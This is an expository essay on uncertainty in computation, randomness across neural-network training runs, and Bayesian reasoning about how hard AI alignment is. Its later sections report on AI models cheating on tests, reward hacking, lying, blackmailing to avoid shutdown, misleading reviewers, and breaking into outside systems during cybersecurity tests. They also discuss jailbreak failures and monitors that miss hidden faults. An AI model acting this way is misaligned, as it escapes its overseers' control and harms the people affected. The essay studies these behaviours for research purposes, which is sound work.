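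Philipp Hennig, Michael Osborne and Mark Girolami argued in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015) that computer programs should return such uncertainties for many kinds of numerical task, including solving differential equations. A differential equation gives the slope of an unknown curve at each point. A program can start with a distribution over possible curves and treat each slope it computes as data. Garrabrant and colleagues note that these methods answer particular numerical questions, whereas their own method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to every question in a language. They also describe probabilistic integration as an immediate practical tool, unlike logical induction.

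A simple prior is standard Brownian motion, a model of a random path. The path starts at 0. Its change over any interval is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance equal to the interval's length, and changes over separate intervals are independent. Before the engineer computes any values after the starting point, the estimate of the integral is 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.58.

She now computes f at the end of each of n equal steps. Between two neighbouring points, the average of all the random paths that pass through both is a straight line. Her estimate of the integral is therefore the area under a series of straight lines, which is the trapezoid rule taught in schools. For a step of length h, the area between the true path and the straight line has a variance of h³/12. The steps are independent and h = 1/n, so the total variance is

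n × (1/n)³ / 12 = 1 / (12n²),

and the standard deviation is 1/(n√12). With four steps, it is about 0.072. If the engineer accepts the prior, she can also decide in advance how much work to do. She needs 29 steps to bring the standard deviation below 0.01.

Suppose f(x) = x². Its values at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 0, 0.0625, 0.25, 0.5625 and 1, so the trapezoid rule gives 0.34375. The true integral is 1/3, so the error is about 0.010, or one seventh of the standard deviation. An error this small has a probability of about 11% under the prior, so it could be luck. But the mismatch grows with the number of steps, n, because the actual error is 1/(6n²), which shrinks much faster than the standard deviation of 1/(n√12).

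| Steps | Actual error for x² | Standard deviation, standard prior | Standard deviation, fitted scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0104 | 0.0722 | 0.0413 |
| 16 | 0.00065 | 0.0180 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 0.000017 | 0.0029 | 0.00033 |

The prior describes x² poorly. A Brownian path is jagged at every scale, so the prior allows for large swings between the computed points, whereas x² is smooth and stays close to the straight lines joining them. Someone who knows that f is smooth should use a prior that favours smooth functions. A common choice is the integral of a Brownian path. The estimate then comes from a smooth curve through the points, and the standard deviation shrinks like 1/n² instead of 1/n.

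The last column of the table shows a partial remedy. It keeps the Brownian prior but chooses the size of its swings to fit the computed values as well as possible (by maximum likelihood). This makes the error bars smaller, but with 100 steps they are still 20 times the actual error, because changing the scale of a jagged prior doesn't make it smooth.

### Are the error bars any good?

A fair test would use many integrals with known answers and count how often the true value falls within the stated range. If the functions are random Brownian paths, a range of 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the estimate contains the true integral 95% of the time. This follows from how the method works, so it doesn't show how well the method will do on the functions that engineers integrate.

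For functions that rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling, the same 95% range always contains the true integral, whatever the number of steps. On each step, such a function stays between its values at the two ends, so with n steps the trapezoid rule's error is at most 1/(2n), while the range extends about 0.57/n on each side. The error bars are therefore too wide for this whole class of functions.

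The error bars can also be much too narrow. The function sin²(4πx) goes up and down four times between 0 and 1, and equals 0 at all five of the points used with four steps. The estimate is therefore 0, but the true integral is 0.5, nearly seven standard deviations away. Fitting the scale makes this worse, because the computed values are all the same. The best fit is then a prior with no variation, and the error bar shrinks to zero. Using five steps would reveal the problem.

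Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues studied this kind of fitting in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation of Deterministic Functions* (2020). For a widely used family of priors, they proved that if the scale is fitted, the error bars become overconfident only slowly at worst as the number of computed values grows, even when the prior is wrong about how smooth the function is. Because the result is about large numbers of values, it is reassuring for someone who can compute thousands but gives little protection to someone who has four.

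### Does a fixed function have a distribution?

A natural objection to the whole approach is that x² is a specific function with one integral, not a random path. It therefore has no distribution, and nothing about it has a variance of 1/(12n²).

The usual reply, as with the covered coin, is that the distribution describes what someone knows about the function before computing its values. This is persuasive when f is the output of a long simulation, since the engineer may know very little about f until she runs it. It is less persuasive for x², because anyone who knows the formula and some calculus can work out the integral exactly. Diaconis's own example, a complicated formula involving exponentials and cosines, lies between these cases. He used it to ask what it means to "know" a function. Someone who has the formula can compute any value of the function, but she knows very little about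 the integral until she does some work.

The formula still entails the value of the integral, so the problem of logical omniscience arises again. Probabilistic numerics avoids it by leaving the formula out of the model. Within the model, f could be any of a vast number of functions, a computed value is an ordinary observation, and the axioms hold without exception. Garber's calculator works in a similar way. But the method also ignores useful information in the formula. For example, x² is smooth and always rising, and the Brownian prior uses neither fact.

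Another reply is that the prior can represent how often each kind of function comes up in the problems users bring to a program for computing integrals, rather than anyone's state of knowledge. The standard deviation then describes the typical size of the program's errors over these problems. This gives the distribution a clear meaning and makes it testable, but the prior has to match the functions that users bring. People usually choose Brownian motion because the mathematics is easy, not because it matches those functions.

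### Work that nobody has done yet

The price of 10 cents for a remote digit and the error bar of 0.072 for an integral both reflect calculations that nobody has done yet. Computing the digit would move the price to $0 or $1, and computing more values of the function would shrink the error bar, but the digit and the integral would stay the same. So it makes little sense to ask for the probability of a calculation's result without saying how much work has gone into it.

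One digit or one integral can't show whether the probabilities were good, so logical induction and probabilistic numerics are both judged over many problems. Someone therefore has to decide which problems belong together. This is easy for remote digits of pi and fairly easy for the integrals that come up in one kind of engineering work, but much harder for Goldbach's conjecture. One mathematician might group it with other conjectures that have survived a search past 10^18, and another with conjectures supported by strong heuristic arguments. These groups may contain very different shares of true conjectures, and neither method gives a rule for choosing between them.

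## Is the result of training a neural network fixed or a matter of chance?

Mathematicians may disagree about which claims to group with Goldbach's conjecture, but for a claim that a training method works, the natural group is repeated runs of that method. Developers can change the random seed each time and count how often the resulting network behaves as intended. The networks often differ, even though each computer only followed its program. Whether the differences count as chance depends on how much of the set-up we hold fixed.

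### Where runs start to differ

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually start at random values. The training program then works through the data in a random order and changes the weights slightly after each batch. Some programs also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, or randomly alter the training examples, for instance by flipping pictures. In reinforcement learning, the network learns from answers it generated by random sampling, so a small early difference can change what it learns from later.

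A pseudo-random number generator produces these choices from the seed by a fixed rule, so the same seed should give the same starting weights and the same order of data. But one program may use several generators. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), for example, used 42 as its main seed and 0 for the component that shuffled the data across two graphics chips, so anyone repeating the run would have to match both.

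Training can give different results even when every seed is fixed. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary from run to run. Programmers can force a fixed order, but this often slows the computation. The training in *Decoupling Perception from Description* didn't use a forced order, so a new run on another system might not produce exactly the same weights.

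Rounding differences are tiny, but training can magnify them. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that two networks whose starting weights differ by a single bit disagree after training about as often as two networks with different seeds. Jordan (2023) confirmed this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, but found that the effect depends on how long training lasts.

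Average scores may still repeat closely. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes a question-answering system that scored 0.5343 after one training run and 0.5333 after a second run with the same seed and data file. The scores from three runs with different data seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054, about five times the gap between the two repeats. This is only one pair of runs, and similar averages don't mean the two systems gave the same answers.

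### One run and one method

Jordan defines a training configuration as everything needed for training except the seed. Suppose that a configuration accepts any of 2^32 seeds (about 4.3 billion), that the hardware always does its sums in the same order, and that we have a definite test of whether a network behaves as intended. Each seed then leads to exactly one network, which either passes or fails. The share of runs that pass is

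(number of seeds that pass) / 2^32.

The share of training runs in which a method yields systems that behave as intended is as settled as a digit of pi, though nobody could afford the runs needed to calculate it. If the share is 0.7, the answer to "does this method yield such systems?" is "in 70% of runs".

People can estimate how often training produces a given result by repeating it with different random seeds. Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times, and 21,736 of the networks, or 36.2%, correctly classified a certain test picture. The share over all possible seeds is very likely within half a percentage point of that figure. Answering yes or no when asked whether the method classifies this picture correctly would be misleading.

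If the order of arithmetic isn't fixed, one seed can lead to several networks, and the share also depends on how often each order occurs, which is a physical fact about the chips. Whether the order involves genuine chance is the same dispute as whether a coin toss does.

| What we specify | What can still vary | Answer to "does it work?" |
|---|---|---|
| Program, data, seeds and order of arithmetic | Nothing | Yes or no |
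| Program, data and seeds | Order of arithmetic | A share of repeats, possibly 0% or 100% |
| Program and data | Seeds and order of arithmetic | A share of runs |
| A general approach, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback | All of these, and the developers' choices | None until developers make their choices |

Different beliefs can lead a researcher to have credence 0.7 that the next training run will work. She may be sure that 70% of runs work, she may think the share is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, or she may have credence 0.7 that every run works and 0.3 that none does. After one successful run, her credence in the next success stays at 0.7 in the first case, rises to about 0.76 in the second and rises to 1 in the third. The difference also matters to anyone combining the risks of several projects, because in the third case the projects all succeed or fail together.

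### Similar scores and different behaviour

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on repeated runs. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, training each one further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added component. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

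McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while random guessing would have scored about 50%. The networks' scores on the ordinary test gave almost no indication of these differences.

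In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on ordinary test data. Nothing in the procedure then favors the network that a developer wants, and something as arbitrary as the random seed may determine which one it returns. They found evidence of underspecification in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, among other areas.

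The seed matters much less when a system faces the kind of data it trained on. Jordan's image classifiers had an average accuracy of 94.42% on 10,000 test pictures, and the best of the 60,000 runs beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Almost all of that gap was luck with those particular pictures. When Jordan split the pictures into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. In another experiment, with 1,000 networks trained on a larger collection of pictures, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary pictures and 0.257 for sketches. The evidence on alignment may therefore be least reliable for situations unlike those in training, which are the ones developers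 worry about most.

Language models also vary in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly consistent. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both among the largest models, and both had sudden spikes in error during training. But models of the same size often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

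Some abilities appear in only some training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size might instead have seen a sudden jump when a run happened to land in the successful cluster.

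They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They replaced some of its final weights with random ones and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% multiple-choice questions, most runs didn't learn to answer in the right format. With 10%, only some did, and above 20%, all did. A model three times as large learned the format reliably from the 10% mixture.

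However, larger networks are not always more uniform. On an English grammar task, Zhao and colleagues found that networks with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

### Unwanted behaviour over repeated runs

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this even when the new data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two ordinary sets of instructions, with five seeds for each combination, and tested them on 440 requests that they should refuse. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, though randomness in generating the answers may account for part of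 the gap. If the most compliance we allowed were 75%, some of these runs would pass and others would fail. When behaviour varies by degrees like this, the share of runs that count as successful depends on where we set the limit.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with models with a billion weights that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different bodies of text, using three seeds for each. They gave all 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised harmful requests.

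| What two models had in common | Average correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.98 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.78 |

Which requests a model wrongly accepts therefore depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data. However, Chang and colleagues attribute about 49% of the variation in the overall rate of wrong acceptances to the data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of examples in safety training. These percentages are rough, and the data's share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

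They also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed and bit-for-bit identical starting weights. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds. Both repeats used the same hardware and software, so the differences between them must have come from how the graphics chips carried out the calculation.

A developer who repeated only the safety training would have found nearly identical patterns of failure, and might have concluded that the random seed hardly matters. A claim that a method works in 70% of runs is therefore incomplete unless it includes which stages of training the runs repeat.

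The results of attempts to reduce misbehaviour can also vary a great deal between training runs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests ways of training models to be more consistent. One of them reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by an average of 27.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in roughly 20% of runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how far a system's behaviour depends on its reasoning, using three reinforcement learning runs for each of two reward rules. For one rule, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have suggested an effect in either direction.

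Other behaviour seems more stable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares five repeats of one fine-tuning set-up and concludes that a single run gives a reasonable estimate for that kind of setting, though it tested only one setting on one model. Training the largest models many times would be prohibitively expensive, so all these studies used small models or repeated only the later stages of training. Any figure for the share of the largest models' training runs that would produce a given behaviour is therefore mostly guesswork.

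### Is the seed only an unknown number?

A sceptic might say that none of this is chance, because if a developer fixes the random seed and the order of arithmetic, the result is settled before training begins. On this view, "70%" describes only her ignorance of what one calculation will produce.

This is correct for a single run. The chance that seed 42 yields a good network is 0 or 1, so Lewis's Principal Principle can't justify a credence of 0.7. Her justification is that she knows of nothing that distinguishes seed 42 from the others. Logical induction gives a similar reason for assigning a 10% probability to each possible value of a remote digit of pi, since no quick rule predicts the digits. If someone found a quick way to recognise good seeds without training the networks, a credence of 0.7 would no longer be reasonable.

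But a developer has to choose a method before she knows how any seed will turn out. If method A works for 70% of seeds and method B for 40%, she should prefer A, other things being equal, even if every run is deterministic. In making that choice, she can treat these shares as chances. The shares don't depend on what she believes. Learning more about random number generators wouldn't change them, but changing the training data might.

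The share matters less if she can recognise a good network after training it. If the share is 0.7 and she trains five networks with randomly picked seeds, the probability that all five fail is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. To pick one that works, she needs a test that detects the fault she is worried about. Ordinary test scores would probably not have helped much in avoiding the shortcut among the 100 BERT networks, since their scores were all within 1.2 percentage points of each other.

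### Faults that every run shares

Even ten runs with randomly chosen seeds can narrow down the share of seeds that produce a network that passes a given test. If all ten networks pass, the share is unlikely to be below 74%, because ten passes in a row would have a probability of less than 5% at any lower share. After a hundred passes in a row, a share below 97% would be equally unlikely. But these figures only describe how often networks pass the test, and every network may have a fault that the test doesn't detect.

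D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, which identically trained networks would be expected to share. They describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks in the photographs. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data. But the marks would be missing when the network had to diagnose a lesion before a doctor had. Retraining with a new seed would probably not help, because every run would learn from the same marked photographs.

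All 100 BERT networks also gave wrong answers to the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples. If each network had independently had a 16% chance of error on every example, the probability of even one example that all 100 got wrong would have been below 1 in 10^75. McCoy and colleagues think that some of the 526 examples are mislabeled, but others required counting or knowledge of the world. The networks were all wrong on about 7.5% of the 7,052 examples on which they were either all right or all wrong, so even complete agreement among 100 runs did not guarantee a right answer.

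Repeated runs can confirm a shared fault once somebody knows what to test for. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made models comply with more harmful requests in every case, but they could see this only by comparing the fine-tuned models with the originals. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines models that misbehave on a wide range of questions after training on risky financial advice. Changing the learning schedule, which controls how quickly the weights change during training, did not eliminate the problem.

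In alignment, shared faults could come from the people who judge a system's answers. If they consistently miss a certain kind of convincing mistake, training will reward it whatever the seed. A hundred networks might then all make the mistake and pass a test that relies on the same judges. Judges who could recognise the mistake would be much more likely to expose it than another hundred runs.

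## What do people mean by asking which world we are in on alignment?

When AI researchers ask "which world" we are in on alignment, they are largely asking whether very capable AI systems will have faults that appear in every run of every known training method and that no test people know how to make would detect. They treat the difficulty of alignment as already fixed, like a tossed coin hidden under a hand, and divide the possible answers into a few scenarios.

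### Three scenarios and a scale

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a well-known version in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and divided this range into three parts.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps turn to policy problems |
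| Intermediate | A catastrophe is possible, but enough focused research can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread them |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | Collect evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that others can prevent dangerous systems |

Anthropic made it a top priority to learn which scenario holds. The boundaries between the three scenarios are less fixed than they look in the table. "Existing techniques" meant those of March 2023, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers have changed their methods since. If today's systems behave well, that may be because developers have done the kind of work that is necessary only in the intermediate scenario.

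Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a finer scale of difficulty in a graph that researchers still argue over. Its labels run from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". Inventors improved the steam engine by building engines and seeing what went wrong. Apollo took an enormous organised effort, but its engineers knew most of the physics they needed. Nobody knows what a solution to P versus NP would look like.

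The order of these labels depends on what the scale measures. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares person-years of effort and concludes that AI safety is harder than the steam engine but probably easier than Apollo. It guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. But far more people worked on Apollo than have ever worked on P versus NP, so by this measure P versus NP might be easier than Apollo. Olah's order makes more sense if the scale measures how little people understand about what they need to do.

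### What sort of fact is it?

Anthropic describes the pessimistic scenario as one in which it is "simply an empirical fact" that people can't control or give values to a system broadly more capable than themselves. Calling this fact empirical means that people would learn it through observation, which doesn't settle whether it could have been otherwise. The same is true of the atomic number of gold, which people also learned through observation.

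Part of the pessimistic claim could be mathematical. Perhaps no training program that people could afford to run, on any data they could collect, would produce a very capable system that behaves as they intend. Another part would concern people, such as how well they can judge work they couldn't have done themselves. "Cannot" might also mean only that people won't find a method in time, which depends partly on decisions they haven't made yet.

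The claim covers methods that nobody has thought of, so no experiment can establish it directly. Similarly, one working method would refute the claim that P ≠ NP, while failed searches can only make it more likely. But someone with a fast algorithm for a hard problem could convince others by producing solutions that are quick to check. Someone with a method for aligning a system more capable than its makers might have no such demonstration. People could have a working method without knowing it, or wrongly believe they have one.

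### Stated credences

Researchers sometimes give probabilities for particular ways in which alignment could prove hard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, recalls three that he gave in early 2024. Each was his credence that one of these difficulties would be a catastrophic problem.

| Route to misalignment | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
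|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on enough text produces a misaligned system by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning accidentally favours a misaligned "persona", one of the characters that a pretrained model can imitate | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world rewards systems for seeking resources and power | 20–25% | No new figure |

Hubinger doesn't combine the figures, and the total probability depends on how the routes overlap. If the routes were independent, the midpoints for 2024 would give about a 37% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Lowering the first to 3% would reduce this to about 34%. If the first two routes could be catastrophic only when the third was too, the total would equal the third figure before and after the revision.

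The small revision reflects evidence from larger models. Hubinger and his coauthors had argued in 2023 that a system trained only to predict text should remain a predictor and not become an agent with its own goals. Developers then trained much larger models, which should have exposed the problem if it existed, and the models remained predictors. Developers had not yet put the third route to a comparable test when Hubinger wrote, because they had done little training on long real-world tasks.

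Other figures depend explicitly on what people do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports Greenblatt's view that existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try, and could fall to 7% given the political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety. Hubinger is confident that developers would succeed if alignment were no harder than the steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this, because governments and developers may not take the danger seriously enough to solve even an easy problem.

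### Two readings of the same progress

Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, has made one of the strongest recent arguments that the problem is tractable. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) describes how nervous he was in early 2025, when companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Many researchers had feared that this kind of training would produce systems that pursue their own goals and hide them. Several models of the time cheated on coding tests or lied, and most of the ones he lists would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

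Anthropic audits its models by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour and another judge what happens. By this measure, the models it released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Simple fixes often worked. After Anthropic added some training data to discourage blackmail and similar behaviour, the rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

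Leike accepts that these remedies rely on people being able to read and understand what a model does. He calls the alignment of superhuman systems unsolved, and says that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks that have no clear right answer. But he thinks people don't need to solve superhuman alignment themselves if they can build a system that is as good at alignment research as human researchers and trustworthy enough to do it. Those researchers could check its work because they are experts in the field, and the system could then help align its more capable successors.

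Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned and supports using AI for alignment research, but he disagrees with Leike about how much can be learned from recent success about the harder problem. The misaligned personas found so far were easy to detect, and often wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. A more capable system might hide such intentions. Hubinger also expects more capable models to be better at imitating a superintelligent AI, so training may start to favour that kind of character over cruder science-fiction villains.

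Leike's evidence counts against one version of the hard scenario, in which more reinforcement learning makes systems steadily harder to correct. It has little bearing on a version in which the trouble starts when people can no longer check the systems' work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that by several measures alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

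Another objection to Leike's plan, from a reader who replied to him, is that automated researchers built from one model, or a few similar ones, would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human scientists make different mistakes and correct one another. Leike suggests asking such systems to replicate their most interesting results many times. That would catch accidental errors but not shared ones, just as retraining a network with a new random seed doesn't remove a fault in its training data.

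### What good behaviour can show

Bayes' rule makes the dispute more precise. Suppose a researcher has credence 0.3 that alignment is easy, 0.5 that it is intermediate and 0.2 that it is hard. Before seeing a new system's test results, she gives good behaviour a probability of 0.9 if alignment is easy, 0.7 if it is intermediate and 0.6 if it is hard. These numbers are invented.

The overall probability of good behaviour is

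0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.74.

If the system behaves well, her credence that alignment is easy becomes 0.27 / 0.74, or about 0.36. Her credences in the other two scenarios become 0.47 and 0.16. Bad behaviour would change her mind more, as the table shows.

| What she has seen | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One good result | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
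| One bad result | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Ten good results, if each is independent within a scenario | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Ten good results, if half of the hard cases always look good | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The last two rows give very different answers, although both start from a probability of 0.6 for one good result in the hard scenario. In the fourth row, each set of tests is a new chance to reveal a hard problem, so ten good results nearly rule out the hard scenario. The last row splits the hard scenario into two equally likely cases. In one, systems always behave well in tests until they are very powerful, and in the other they behave well only 20% of the time. Ten good results nearly rule out the second case but don't count against the first. The researcher ends up more worried than she began, because even an easy problem would have produced an occasional bad result.

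The figure of 0.46 is no cause for alarm by itself, since it depends on invented numbers and on the assumption that occasional failures in the easy scenario are independent. But whatever the numbers, evidence can't rule out a hypothesis that makes that evidence almost certain. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Someone who believes in late failure can't count present good behaviour in her favour either, so her credence in it has to come from other arguments, such as Hubinger's.

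She needs observations whose probabilities differ more between the scenarios. She could start by finding out what the tests miss. Researchers can deliberately train a model, known as a model organism, to have a hidden fault, and ask auditors who don't know about the fault to find it. If the auditors nearly always succeed, a clean audit of an ordinary model is stronger evidence that it has no hidden fault. Suppose better audits reduced the probability of a good result in the hard scenario from 0.6 to 0.2 and left the other two probabilities unchanged. One good result would then lower her credence in that scenario from 0.20 to 0.06. This reasoning assumes that natural faults are no harder to find than planted ones, and nobody can be sure of that.

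Hubinger also hopes for evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A more capable system can pretend better in a test, but it isn't clear that it can also avoid thinking about the pretence. He would also use model organisms to study training on long tasks before it causes trouble in practice. Correct predictions of how a new kind of training will affect behaviour would be useful too, because people could make them before they had to rely on the result.

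### Evidence from 2026

The most direct new evidence that alignment is tractable came in August 2026, from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave ten known problems, including deception and flattery, to teams of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents invented training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and used the scores to improve their next attempt. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had not seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

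On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

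These results weakly favour the easy and intermediate scenarios over the hard one. The agents worked on problems people already know how to measure, and Hubinger would expect success there even if the rest of alignment is very hard. If someone gives such results a probability of 0.9 in the first two scenarios and 0.7 in the hard one, her credence in the hard one should fall from 0.20 to 0.16. She should be cautious about lowering it further. Training against a single test didn't produce improvements that carried over to others, and the hardest problems may have no good tests at all. Monitors also caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, including eight in which an agent tried to mislead a reviewer, and they may have missed others.

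A second piece of evidence is reassuring about current models but gives almost no indication of which scenario holds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The rating refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, whose main claims include that the models probably have no strong ability to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that behaviour may change suddenly with scale.

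If alignment is hard and failures come late, present models would still be too weak to do much damage, and an honest assessor would call the risk low. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.20 in this hard scenario, and gives a low rating a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.95 in the easier scenarios. On seeing the low rating, she should lower her credence in the hard scenario to 0.19. Outside agreement makes the rating more credible but no more informative about which scenario we are in. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic kept the rating for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

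The year's failures are more informative. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". Within a week, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test partner had told the models they had no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of these incidents and a fourth. It had first attributed the break-ins mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now concluded that some of the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and pursued their task recklessly.

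Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, the month Leike published his essay, and the company didn't find it until August. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

This counts against the easy scenario, perhaps by a factor of two or three. Suppose a researcher thinks that audits would miss failures like these with probability 0.2 if alignment is easy and 0.5 otherwise. Starting from the original credences, her probability for easy falls to 0.15, while intermediate rises to 0.61 and hard to 0.24. The incidents should also make a clean audit less reassuring to her, since she now knows what audits have missed.

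It is harder to say whether the incidents favour the hard scenario over the intermediate one. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal their actions, so these were not the patient, hidden agents of Hubinger's third route. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One would expect such an improvement if ordinary research can fix the problem. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so they might behave better or worse in a real case. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, such as models getting around restrictions on access to data. These cases fit both scenarios about equally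 well.

Companies' decisions are weaker evidence than their test results. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to raise its alignment standards first, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution and wasn't prompted by any incident or specific concern. A careful company might take the same precaution in any of the three scenarios.

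## How can one reason about a world where alignment is hard if it may be impossible?

Researchers who are unsure how hard alignment is work out what follows in a world where it is hard and in a world where it is easy. But if the difficulty is partly a mathematical matter, one of those worlds may be impossible, like a world where a digit of pi is different.

Mathematicians can reason usefully from assumptions that may be impossible. By 1918 Erich Hecke had shown that an old conjecture of Gauss's about number systems follows from a generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn showed that it also follows if that hypothesis is false, which completed the proof. If mathematical truths are necessary, as is commonly held, one of these assumptions is impossible, but nobody yet knows which.

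### Two kinds of "if"

"If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did" is plainly true, since the play exists, but "If Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, someone else would have" is probably false. The first is an indicative conditional, which is about what to conclude if something turns out to be so. The second is a subjunctive conditional, which is about what would have happened if things had been different.

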